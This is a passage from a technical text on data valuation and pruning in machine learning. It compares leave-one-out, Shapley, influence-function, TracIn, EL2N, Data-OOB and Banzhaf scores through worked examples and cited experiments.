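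LOO's poor results probably have less to do with fairness than with how its scores are computed and used. Accuracy on 1,000 patients moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and removing one of 1,000 training patients will often change no predictions. Many patients must therefore tie at zero, and their order within the tie is random. The test also deletes hundreds of patients using scores computed once, but a LOO score measures only the effect of removing one patient from the full dataset.

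The Shapley estimates avoid both problems because they rely on small coalitions, where one patient matters more. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm adds records in random orders, stops once performance is close to that of the full set, and counts every later contribution as zero. These late contributions are much the same as the ones LOO measures. When Ghorbani and Zou computed contributions for only the first quarter of each order, the ranking still had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

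Jia, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, worked out the contrast exactly for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts by a vote among the K training records most similar to the test case. Removing a record outside the K nearest changes no votes, so its LOO score is zero. If one of the K is removed, the next nearest record replaces it, and the score is 1/K, 0 or −1/K, depending on the two records' labels. With K = 5 and 1,000 records, the 995 records outside the nearest five all score zero for any given test case.

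The paper proves that Shapley scores put any two records with different scores in the right order of usefulness, while LOO does so only when both are among the K nearest. It defines usefulness as the expected gain from adding a record to a random data set. The Shapley value measures nearly the same thing by definition, so the theorem holds, but the comparison somewhat favors Shapley scores. A second result concerns models trained with privacy protection, which hides the effect of any one record. This result compares upper bounds on the scores, and a smaller upper bound for LOO does not prove that its actual scores are lower.

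### Three numbers and their mean

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can also rank the same records in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model predicts the mean of its training values, which are 1, 1 and 4. The right answer is 2, and the utility is 4 − (prediction − 2)². With no data, the model predicts 0, so the empty coalition has utility zero.

| Coalition | Prediction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
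| No records | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both 1s | 1 | 3 |
| The 4 alone | 4 | 0 |
| One 1 and the 4 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |

Removing one of the 1s lowers the utility from 4 to 3.75, so each 1 has a LOO score of 0.25. Removing the 4 lowers it to 3, so the 4 has a score of 1. The Shapley value averages what a point adds over every order in which the points can be added. The 4 adds 0 when it comes first, 0.75 when it comes second and 1 when it comes last. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.58. The two 1s split the remaining 3.42 equally and get about 1.71 each.

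LOO ranks the 4 highest, while the Shapley value ranks it lowest. The 4 gives a poor estimate on its own but improves the estimate from the other two records. An analyst who has all three records and can protect only one from loss should protect the 4. If she has none and can buy one, she should buy a 1.

### Influence functions

Even n + 1 training runs are too many for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. Their technique comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few data points can sway an estimate.

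L(z, θ) is the loss of a model with parameters θ on record z, and it grows with the model's error. Training finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over the n training records. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Give record z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ). The minimum shifts slightly.

2. At a minimum the slope is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε × g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the record's loss: its slope in each parameter. The parameters must move until the slope of the average loss cancels this. How fast that slope changes is given by the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, so the required move is −ε H⁻¹ g(z).

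3. Each record has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters move by (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z).

4. The test loss changes by its own gradient, g(test), times that move.

With minus the test loss as the utility, this gives

estimated LOO(z) = (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. A positive score means that the loss would rise without z.

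The gradients alone would measure similarity, and the Hessian corrects for the other records. If those records strongly constrain the parameters in some direction, z has little effect in that direction. Koh and Liang demonstrate this with a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appears to help the model recognise a test 7, but including it shows that many are harmful because the model represents them differently from the test image.

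A model with p parameters has a Hessian H with p² entries, too many to store for a large network. Koh and Liang avoid building it by solving once for H⁻¹ g(test) and multiplying the result by each training record's gradient. To check the estimates, they trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits and picked a test digit it misclassified. They removed the 500 most influential training images one at a time, retraining after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

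The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum, and that training has reached it. It also assumes that removing one record is a small change, which is reasonable for one image in 55,000 but not for one of the three numbers. With all three numbers, the prediction is exactly 2, so the test loss is at its lowest, its gradient is zero, and every record gets an influence score of 0. Removing any of them would raise the test loss, but a linear estimate made where the gradient is zero predicts no change.

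If the right answer were 3, the estimates would be −0.67 for each 1 and 1.33 for the 4, compared with true LOO scores of −0.75 and 3. The signs and the order are right, but the estimate for the 4 is less than half its true score.

The influence scores add up to exactly zero in both cases, as they always do, because the gradients of all the training records cancel out at the training minimum. Influence functions therefore fail efficiency more thoroughly than LOO does. A market that paid by influence scores would have to collect from some owners every dollar it gave to the others.

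Influence functions keep additivity for any performance measure that changes smoothly with the parameters, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips, so analysts use a smooth loss in its place. Exact copies of a training example have the same gradient and so get the same score.

Influence scores do not, however, satisfy the general symmetry and null-player properties, because both concern contributions to coalitions and the influence formula uses only the model trained on all the data. If the target is still 2 and the training values are 4/3 and 4, the 4 alone has utility 0, the same as no data. The 4/3 alone gives a prediction 2/3 too low, and the two together give one 2/3 too high, so the utility is about 3.56 either way. The 4 is therefore a null player, and its LOO score and Shapley value are both zero. Its influence score is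 −0.89, because giving the 4 slightly less weight would improve the prediction, even though removing it entirely would make the prediction 2/3 too low.

Symmetry fails in a similar way. Suppose the training records are 1 and 3, and the performance measure is equal at predictions of 1 and 3 but rising at 2. The two records are interchangeable in every coalition, yet their influence scores have opposite signs.

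### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed TracIn, a score that doesn't require removing any records. In the idealised version, each training update uses a single record, and a record's score is the sum of the drops in test loss from its updates over the whole run. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that earlier methods vary the training set, while TracIn keeps it fixed and follows the parameters over time.

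TracIn credits records for their contributions in one fixed order, the order in which training used them. It has a form of efficiency, since the credits add up to the total drop in test loss during training. But it fails symmetry because a record used early in training can receive more credit than an identical copy used later.

Evaluating the test loss after every update would be slow, and real updates use a batch of records at once. The practical version replaces each drop in loss with a first-order estimate and uses a few saved snapshots of the model, called checkpoints:

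TracIn(z, test) = sum over checkpoints of (step size) × g(test) · g(z)

The dot multiplies the two gradients as before, without a Hessian. Copies now get equal scores, since they have equal gradients at every checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues regard that as an improvement on the ideal version, because the order in which training visits records changes from run to run. But the scores add up to the total drop in loss only approximately. To first order, each gradient product is also the record's Shapley value in the game that *Data Shapley in One Training Run* defines for a single update.

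In the three-number example, the prediction starts at 0 and moves in tiny steps, each using all three records. The test loss falls from 4 to 0, so the scores add up to 4. Each 1 pulls the prediction upwards until it reaches 1, then holds it back by the same amount on the way to 2, so each 1 scores zero and the record with value 4 receives the full score of 4.

| Rule | Each 1 | The 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
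| LOO | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.71 | 0.58 | 4 |
| Influence function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TracIn | 0 | 4 | 4 |

TracIn and the Shapley value both distribute the full 4, and they do it in opposite orders.

The five-record example has no parameters and therefore no gradients, so neither influence functions nor TracIn can score it without further assumptions about the model. An accurate estimate of LOO would give each copy a score of zero. Pruthi and colleagues criticize influence functions for this, because deleting one copy is likely to have no effect even though the copies matter together. TracIn gives some credit to every copy that helped reduce the loss.

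Across all the properties, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influence function | For exact copies only | No | For smooth measures | No, the total is zero |
| TracIn, ideal | No | No | Yes, over test losses | Yes, for the loss drop in one run |
| TracIn, checkpoints | For exact copies only | No | Yes, over test losses | Approximately |

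Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether the scores could find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and ranked the training images by each one's influence on its own loss, which tends to be large for mislabelled images. Inspecting the first 20% of the ranking uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels with TracIn and fewer than half with influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer of the network, because the full Hessian required too much computation. The result is better evidence about finding errors than about estimating the effect of removing a record, because the test never removes one.

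### How well the estimates track real removal

Checking an influence score against real removal is hard because training is random. Two runs on the same data, with different starting parameters and a different order of records, produce different models. This noise can hide the effect of removing a single record. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on data about concrete and removed one record at a time. The outputs varied so much between runs, and so little between removals, that the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. The correlation rose when the comparison used averages over a very large number of runs. So the LOO effect is real, but hardly anyone could do enough training runs to measure it for a large model.

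Most checks therefore remove many records at once. In the standard check, the linear datamodeling score, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training data. They predict each retrained model's output by summing the influence scores of the records in its subset, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured how much noise remains with this method. For an image network on CIFAR-10, the variance between runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance caused by changing the subset. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

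By their formula, a ratio of 3.43 means that even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with the common practice of averaging five runs per subset. Published scores therefore understate how good the estimates are, by a lot on some data sets and by little on others. Vary and colleagues show how to correct for this with as few as two runs per subset. The correction doesn't help with copies, because a sum of near-zero scores still doesn't measure the effect of removing all of them.

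Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on language models of the GPT-2 type, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a grammatical pattern, such as "there are few cars" rather than "there are all cars", they removed every training sentence that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model had learned the pattern, the removed sentences must have taught it. They then checked whether three versions of influence functions ranked those sentences highly, and ran a similar test with facts such as the capital of Poland.

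High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact in question, and the results varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the version of the method. A high score for a sentence without the pattern or fact is not necessarily an error, because the sentence may have taught the model something related. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a concurrent study of 15 grammatical phenomena in which removing high-scoring sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing equally many random ones. They also cite work on larger models in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases.

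The evidence from data pricing is thinner and less encouraging. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) compared influence scores with measured training gains in several subject areas. In some areas the two were negatively correlated, so data with higher scores tended to help less. The tests were very small, and the paper suggests that tiny training sets make the Hessian unreliable. It uses influence only as a supplementary signal in setting prices.

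Part of the mismatch arises because large networks do not have strictly convex losses and developers rarely train them to a minimum, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Engineers add a correction to make it invertible. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that this correction changes the quantity being estimated, so it is no longer the LOO effect.

### The model as trained

Some researchers answer that the new quantity is useful in its own right. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets an influence score as how strongly the trained model's grammatical preferences would respond if a sentence had more weight, not as a forecast of retraining without the sentence. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) narrows the question to a single run. With the starting parameters and data order fixed, the model's output depends only on the weights of the records, and one can compute its exact derivative with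 respect to those weights by working back through every training step. The resulting scores describe only that run, and the ranking may change with another random seed.

This restriction matters little to an engineer who wants to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer, because she only needs to explain the history of that one model. It matters more when the scores are used to set prices for data, because it would be odd to pay a patient more or less depending on a random seed.

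Exact LOO is the right measure of the effect of removing one record from the full training set. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the hospital wants to know how much accuracy its model will lose. The LOO score is that loss by definition, apart from training noise. The Shapley value is unsuitable here because it averages in the patient's effect on models trained with ten or fifty records, which the hospital will never use. A LOO score of zero is correct if two other copies of the record remain, since removing one then causes no loss.

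Leave-one-out (LOO) scores are a bad basis for payment when the data contains duplicates. If three people owned copies of the same record, a hospital that paid by LOO would offer each of them nothing, because removing one copy leaves the other two. But if all three owners withdrew, the model would lose everything it had learned from the record.

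## Scores used to prune training sets

An engineer with more data than she can train on may only need to know which records she can delete without making the model much worse, not what each record is worth. Researchers call this deletion pruning, and they have proposed many scores for choosing which records to delete.

In 2019, Jia and colleagues mentioned influence functions, coresets, and rules that drop the least influential records of a support vector machine as possible ways to value data. They left open whether these methods have the properties they wanted, such as fairness. Influence functions mostly lack these properties, as do the other two methods and the scores that researchers now take from neural networks during training, and one short argument shows this for nearly all of them.

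### Scores taken from training

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network forgets each record. The network goes through the training set many times, and a record's count goes up by one whenever the network misclassifies it after classifying it correctly on the previous pass. A record that the network never gets right counts as forgotten infinitely often. The engineer then deletes records, starting with those forgotten least often.

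Many records have a forgetting count of zero. In all five training runs, the network learned the same 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and never forgot them. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%. The unforgettable photographs were typically obvious, such as a plane against a clear sky, and the most forgotten ones were ambiguous.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a signal that appears earlier in training. Each training step moves the parameters by a sum of the gradients of the records in the batch, so leaving out record z changes the step by g(z). The effect of this on the loss of any other example is at most a constant times |g(z)|, the length of that gradient. Their GraNd score is this length, averaged over several networks with different random starting parameters. A second score, EL2N, is simpler to compute:

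GraNd(z) = average of |g(z)|

EL2N(z) = average of |p(z) − y(z)|

p(z) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible labels, and y(z) has a 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. EL2N is therefore the size of the network's error on the record. It is proportional to GraNd under some simplifying assumptions about the network, and it worked better than GraNd in the experiments. Paul and colleagues averaged it over ten networks, each trained for about 20 epochs.

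The bound behind GraNd limits the size of a record's effect but not its direction. TracIn takes the dot product of the record's gradient g(z) and the test gradient g(test), so a record that raises the test loss gets a negative score. GraNd drops g(test), the only part of that formula that refers to the test set.

The first version of Paul and colleagues' *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, found that GraNd did no better than random pruning at that stage. The original result came from a bug in a software library, which loaded the latest saved network when the code requested the untrained one. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch did reproduce the EL2N results.

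### Scores taken from the data

Other scores need no training run on the task. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, used a network trained on unlabelled images to turn each image into a list of numbers. They grouped these lists into clusters and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Images near a centre tend to be typical and redundant, so the method deletes them first.

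Leverage scores are an older idea from linear regression. The leverage of a record is how far the model's prediction for that record moves when its recorded answer changes by one unit. If X is the table of inputs and x its row for record i, then

leverage(i) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Leverage scores are computed from the inputs alone, so a wrong label does not affect them. Predicting the mean of 1, 1 and 4 is a regression whose only input is a constant. Each record has a leverage of 1/3, because raising any one value by 1 raises the mean by 1/3. Leverage scores always add up to the number of parameters the regression fits, which is 1 here. The Shapley values of the same three records differ and add up to 4.

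A coreset is a small subset of the records, usually weighted, on which the training loss stays close to the loss on the full data. For the three numbers, one 1 with weight 2 and the 4 with weight 1 form a perfect coreset, since their weighted mean is still 2. For the five records, a coreset might keep A1 with weight 3 and drop A2 and A3. This violates symmetry because it treats identical records differently, but it is a sensible way to choose a subset, since a second copy adds nothing. Proofs that a coreset works usually need a convex loss, and Paul and colleagues regard whether coresets are useful for neural networks as a question for experiments.

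The pruning rules for support vector machines have the strongest guarantee, which is that training on the remaining records gives exactly the same model as training on all of them. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible, and only some of the records, the support vectors, determine where it lies. *Scaling SVM and Least Absolute Deviations via Exact Data Reduction* (2013) gives a rule that finds many of the other records in a single scan before training, with negligible computation. The method in *Safe Sample Screening for Support Vector Machines* (2014) also never discards a support vector.

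A record that these rules delete has a LOO score of zero, but it may still have a positive Shapley value. Suppose a negative case lies at −1 on a line and positive cases lie at 1 and 2. The boundary is at 0, halfway between −1 and 1, and the case at 2 is not a support vector. Without the case at 1, the boundary would move to 0.5 and the case at 2 would become a support vector. Suppose also that a model trained on only one class gets five of ten test cases right, the boundary at 0.5 gets nine and the boundary at 0 gets all ten. Counting right answers beyond the first five, the Shapley values are about 3.17 for the case at −1, 1.17 for the case at 1 and 0.67 for the case at 2. Someone who has all three records is right to delete the case at 2, but it is harder to justify paying its owner nothing.

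### Why scores that ignore the utility fail

None of these scores depends on the test. Forgetting counts and error norms come from the training records and the learning algorithm, and leverage comes from the inputs alone. The utility function depends on the training records, the algorithm and the test. If the hospital keeps its data and its algorithm but tests the model on different patients, the utilities change and the scores stay the same.

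Suppose the five-record example has two possible labels, so that EL2N is √2 times the probability the network gives to the label that was not recorded. Suppose also that early in training the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 for each copy of A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for D. D's recorded label is wrong, but the mistake does no harm on the ten test questions.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B | D |
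|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL2N | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

Now change the test and see which properties hold.

- Efficiency: on the six questions that a copy of A can answer, the full set is worth 0.6. On the three that B can answer, it is worth 0.3. The EL2N scores add up to about 2 in both cases. No fixed list of scores can add up to two different totals.
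- Null player: no record helps with the tenth question. On a test with only that question, every coalition has utility zero and all five records should score zero.
- Additivity: split the ten questions into two tests of five. Each record has the same EL2N score on both halves and on the whole, but additivity requires the score on the whole to be the sum of the other two. A number equals twice itself only if it is zero.
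- Symmetry: on the tenth question alone, all five records are interchangeable and should have equal scores.

Any score that ignores the utility, including EL2N, fails all four Shapley properties if it ranks one record above another. Such a score can satisfy the null-player property or additivity only by giving every record zero, and symmetry only by giving every record the same number. It cannot satisfy efficiency.

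These comparisons never arise for someone who only ever uses one test, so additivity rules nothing out, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor makes them add up to 0.9. In general, turning any positive scores into fixed percentages and dividing the full set's value by those percentages gives a rule that is both efficient and additive. But the other two properties still fail on the one test. D's owner would receive about $579 of the analyst's $900 for a record that adds nothing, and two photographs that each answer three questions of their own would get different payments if the network learned one of them sooner.

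For an engineer choosing which records to keep, the ranking is the more immediate problem. The two records with the highest EL2N scores, D and B, together have a utility of 0.3, while a random pair averages 0.66.

### Wrong labels

The error norm is large when the network's prediction is far from the label, which happens with mislabeled photographs as well as with hard but informative ones. Keeping the examples with the highest scores therefore keeps both kinds.

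Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and found that the most forgotten records were those with wrong labels, none of which was unforgettable. They also removed blocks of 5,000 records from the original data, one block at a time. Removing blocks with higher forgetting counts mostly hurt the model more, but the trend reversed for the blocks with the highest counts, which suggests that some of the most forgotten records were harmful.

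To adjust the method, Paul and colleagues sorted the records by EL2N, trained on a window holding 40% of them, and slid the window towards higher scores. Accuracy rose until the window reached the highest scores. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring records, and it left out more when 10% of the labels were random. The engineer therefore has to choose where the window starts and ends by checking accuracy on held-out data. The procedure then uses the utility again, but only to select the window, so good and bad records inside it are still treated the same. Paul and colleagues also warn against dropping high-scoring records without such a check, because a hard record may be the only example of a rare group.

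Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested a cruder adjustment, which was to delete the highest-scoring records first instead of the lowest. They gave 30% of the records wrong labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset they generated. Accuracy collapsed for both EL2N and forgetting counts when low scores were deleted first. Deleting high scores first raised accuracy at the start of pruning, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the reversed EL2N ranking did about as well as a ranking made with knowledge of which labels were wrong. On clean data, reversing the order made little difference under moderate pruning. The engineer therefore needs some idea of how many labels are wrong to choose which end of the ranking to delete, whereas a harmful record's Shapley value is usually negative whatever the amount of noise.

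### LAVA and Data-OOB

Some scores measure records against data outside the training set without averaging over coalitions. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed *LAVA* to give a value that a seller could quote before the buyer chooses a learning algorithm. It computes the least total effort needed to turn the training set into a held-out validation set, where moving a record takes more effort the further its features and label are from the target's. A record's score is how fast that total would fall if the record had more weight and all the others had less to compensate.

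Each LAVA score compares a record with the average of the rest, so the scores always add up to zero, as influence scores do. They change when the validation set changes, so the argument about fixed scores does not apply directly. But a record can be close to the validation data without improving predictions. If the validation set contains only a question that no record helps to answer, the nearer records still score higher, which breaks the null-player property and symmetry. Additivity fails because pooling two validation sets creates a new matching problem, whose solution need not be the sum of the old ones. Exact copies get equal scores. LAVA works well as an inspection tool. When Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the CIFAR-10 images, all of them were among the first 15,000 that the method flagged.

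Kwon and Zou (2023), in *Data-OOB*, argue that the fair-division axioms may have little relevance to machine learning, and propose a score that does not use them. They train many small models, such as decision trees, each on a random sample of the records drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out some records, which are "out of bag" for that model. A record's score is the share of the models trained without it that predict its label correctly. A single set of trees is enough for all the records, and scoring a million records with 100 input variables took less than 2.25 hours on a single processor.

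The average of the Data-OOB scores equals a standard estimate of the models' accuracy. This resembles the Shapley value's efficiency property, but efficiency requires the scores to sum to the utility. The scores are also additive, in that adding two scoring rules for predictions adds the Data-OOB scores they produce. The null-player property fails, and symmetry holds only for exact copies.

Data-OOB fails badly in the five-record example. Assume that a model predicts a record correctly only if it trained on a copy of that record. A sample that misses A1 consists of five draws from the other four records, and the probability that it also misses A2 and A3 is 1/32. Each copy of A therefore scores 31/32, or about 0.97. No other record resembles B, so B scores 0, the same as D. Data-OOB measures how well models trained on the other records predict a given record. This is useful for finding wrong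 labels, and Kwon and Zou report that Data-OOB beat several Shapley-based methods at this task on 12 datasets, but it gives the least credit to records that no other record can replace.

### The case for pruning

Pruning scores are meant for choosing training records, not dividing money, so their failure to satisfy any of the four properties may not matter. Coresets even do better by breaking symmetry. Pruning scores also take little compute. Training ten networks for 20 epochs each takes 200 epochs, the length of one ordinary training run on CIFAR-10, and forgetting counts can be collected during a single run with no extra training. A leave-one-out ranking of the same 50,000 images would take 50,001 runs. Toneva and colleagues also showed that a small network can do the scoring for a large one. They ranked the records with a network that trained in two hours, and a network that needed eight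 hours still performed nearly as well without the lowest-ranked 30%.

In early experiments, Toneva and colleagues removed 30% of CIFAR-10 with no real loss of accuracy, and Paul and colleagues removed half of it and slightly improved accuracy. Paul and colleagues could remove 25% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10. Sorscher and colleagues found that most existing scores worked poorly on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. However, they could drop 20% of the images with little loss by using distance to a cluster centre as the score, which did not require labels. They also argued that, in theory, a good enough score could make the error fall exponentially with the size of the training set, instead of by the usual slow power law.

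Heavy pruning has been less successful. Ayed and Hayou (*Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, 2023) explain why pruning by score tends to do worse than random pruning when 30% or less of the data remains. A random subset has the same mix of records as the whole, so with enough data the model trained on it approaches the best model of its kind. A subset of only high-scoring records has a different mix, so the model approaches the best fit to that mix instead, and collecting more data does not close the gap. They suggest choosing part of the retained data at random, 10% in one test, but do not claim that this always beats random pruning.

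Sorscher and colleagues found that it is better to keep the hard records when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce. A model trained on little data has not yet learned the basics, so it cannot make use of the exceptions.

### Comparisons with random pruning

*Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) reports the following accuracies, which show how the gap changes as more of ImageNet is pruned. A network trained on all the images was 73.6% accurate.

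| Share of images deleted | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning with full use of labels | 73.3 | 72.3 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| Random | 72.2 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 52.3 |
| Distance to a cluster centre | 70.9 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 30.6 |

Good pruning beats random deletion here at every level, by 1.1 points with 30% of the images deleted and by 7.7 points with 90% deleted. The distance score does worse than random deletion at every level, and much worse when more than 30% are deleted. The choice of score matters as much in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025). In one of its tests, with 70% of the records deleted, accuracy was 26.1% with a random subset, 41.1% with forgetting counts and 8.1% with EL2N.

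These comparisons fix the size of the subset and leave out the time it takes to choose it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, counted selection and training time together. They compared 11 methods, including two kinds of random choice, at a total of 16 time budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet with 100,000 images. At each budget, every method used its best tested combination of subset size and training length. One of three simple strategies won at every budget: a random subset balanced across the classes, a fresh random subset in every epoch, or the whole dataset for fewer epochs.

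With about 18 hours of computing on one graphics processor, training on all of ImageNet for fewer epochs reached 66.2% accuracy, and training on a balanced random subset reached 65.8%. Herding, a 2009 method that picks records whose average matches their class average, reached 64.1% after almost five and a half hours of selection.

Herding picks better subsets than random selection when the subset is small. With 10% of Tiny ImageNet, it was 3.9 points more accurate than a random subset but took 2.65 times as long. A random subset would match its accuracy with about 14% of the data, and the time herding spent on selection would have been enough to train on 30%. EL2N did worse than random selection at that size, and on 5% of CIFAR-10 it reached 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.5%. This was partly because Liu and Han computed the scores after a single epoch, but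 computing them after 20 epochs, as Paul and colleagues did, still left EL2N at least 26 points behind random selection.

Their benchmark covers image classification with one family of small networks and leaves out some newer methods that mix hard and easy records. It also shows that training many times on the same subset does not justify a method that chooses worse than chance. Reuse spreads the computation spent on selection over many runs, but a random subset saves the same training time and takes almost no computation to choose. With at least half the data left, forgetting counts often performed best, though their lead shrank as the subset grew. Freese and Theunissen likewise found a gain of only about 2 points over random deletion on clean CIFAR-10 with 40% of the records removed.

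Comparisons of computing time leave out the time people spend labelling records by hand. Choosing a good subset before labelling saves people's time as well as the computer's, but EL2N and forgetting counts can't be used for this because they need the labels. *Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) describes a method that uses only each record's position among the others, without labels or training. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method's average accuracy matched or beat random choice at every subset size tested.

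## The Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley

Pruning scores that ignore test performance fail all four Shapley properties. The Banzhaf value and Beta Shapley still use the utility function and give up only efficiency. Many rules have the other three properties, so choosing one requires a further criterion.

### The case against efficiency

Kwon and Zou argued in *Beta Shapley* that the scores need not add up to one, and Wang and Jia (2022) repeated the argument in *Data Banzhaf*. The utility of a training set is usually test accuracy, not money, so there is no sum to share out. Many uses also need only a ranking, which stays the same if every score doubles.

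Neither point is a reason to abandon the Shapley value, which also provides a ranking. To justify abandoning it, Kwon and Zou need the stronger claim that efficiency does harm. Efficiency forces a rule to give every coalition size the same total weight, and they argue that other weights separate good records from bad ones better.

Game theorists dropped the efficiency property decades earlier, for a different reason. In *Value theory without efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) worked out which rules remain without it. They explain in their 1979 discussion paper of the same title that they wanted to describe a player's prospects in a game rather than find a fair division, for which "efficiency is a natural requirement".

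### Semivalues

In the proof that only the Shapley value has all four properties, efficiency gives each of the s members of a unanimity game a share of 1/s. Without efficiency, the share can differ. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) lists the shares for several rules. Under the Banzhaf value, which lawyer John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power, each member gets 1/2ˢ⁻¹. If three records have value only when used together, each gets a quarter of that value, and the remaining quarter is not assigned.

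The rules that remain are the semivalues. Wang and Jia write them all in one form:

s(i, U) = (1/n) × sum over k from 1 to n of w(k) × [sum of i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of k − 1 other records]

The weight w(k) depends only on the size of the coalition. The sum of each w(k) times the number of coalitions of k − 1 other records must equal n. This makes the score a weighted average, so a record that adds 0.3 to every coalition scores 0.3. The table gives w(k) for three rules and, for five records, the combined weight of the coalitions of each size.

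| Rule | w(k) | No others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | n if k = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 / (number of coalitions of k − 1 others) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Banzhaf value | n/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, and most coalitions are of medium size. In the five-record example, A1 adds 0.6 to 4 of the 16 coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.15. The other two copies also score 0.15, B scores 0.3 and D scores 0. The five values sum to 0.75, compared with a utility of 0.9 for the full set.

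Dubey and colleagues proved that these weighted averages are the only rules with four properties. *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* (Li and Yu, 2023) lists them as linearity, symmetry, monotonicity (a record that never lowers the utility does not get a negative score) and a stronger null-player property (a record that adds the same amount c to every coalition scores c).

1. By linearity, the score of record i is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the coalitions.
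2. Take any non-empty coalition S without i, and a utility function that is 1 for S and for S with i, and 0 for every other coalition. Record i never changes the utility, so it scores 0, and the weights on these two coalitions must cancel. The utilities therefore enter the score only as marginal contributions, U(S with i) − U(S).
3. By symmetry, renaming the records cannot matter, so the weight on a marginal contribution depends only on the size of S.
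4. Let the utility be 1 for every coalition of more than k records and 0 for the rest. Record i adds 1 to each coalition of exactly k others and 0 to all other coalitions, so its score is the combined weight of that size. By monotonicity, that weight is not negative.
5. If i adds 1 to every coalition, its score is the sum of all the weights. By the stronger null-player property, that sum is 1.

Both *Beta Shapley* and *Data Banzhaf* omit monotonicity from their axioms. Strictly, this allows rules with negative weights, though none of the rules they test has any.

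The 1981 definition also contains a condition, which Li and Yu spell out, that links data sets of different sizes. Adding a record that never changes the utility must leave all the other scores unchanged, so A1 should score the same whether or not D is in the data set. Given this condition, every semivalue is an average of weighted Banzhaf values. Record i's weighted Banzhaf value is its expected contribution when each other record joins the coalition independently with probability t, and a semivalue averages these over some distribution of t. For LOO t is always 1, for the Banzhaf value it is always 1/2, and for the Shapley value it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

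A1 adds 0.6 only if both other copies are absent, which happens with probability (1 − t)². Its score is the average of 0.6 × (1 − t)² over t, which can be any number from 0 to 0.6 depending on the distribution chosen for t. B scores 0.3 and D scores 0 under every semivalue. The properties that remain without efficiency therefore determine the scores of B and D, but not whether a copy of A ranks above B or level with D.

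### Beta Shapley

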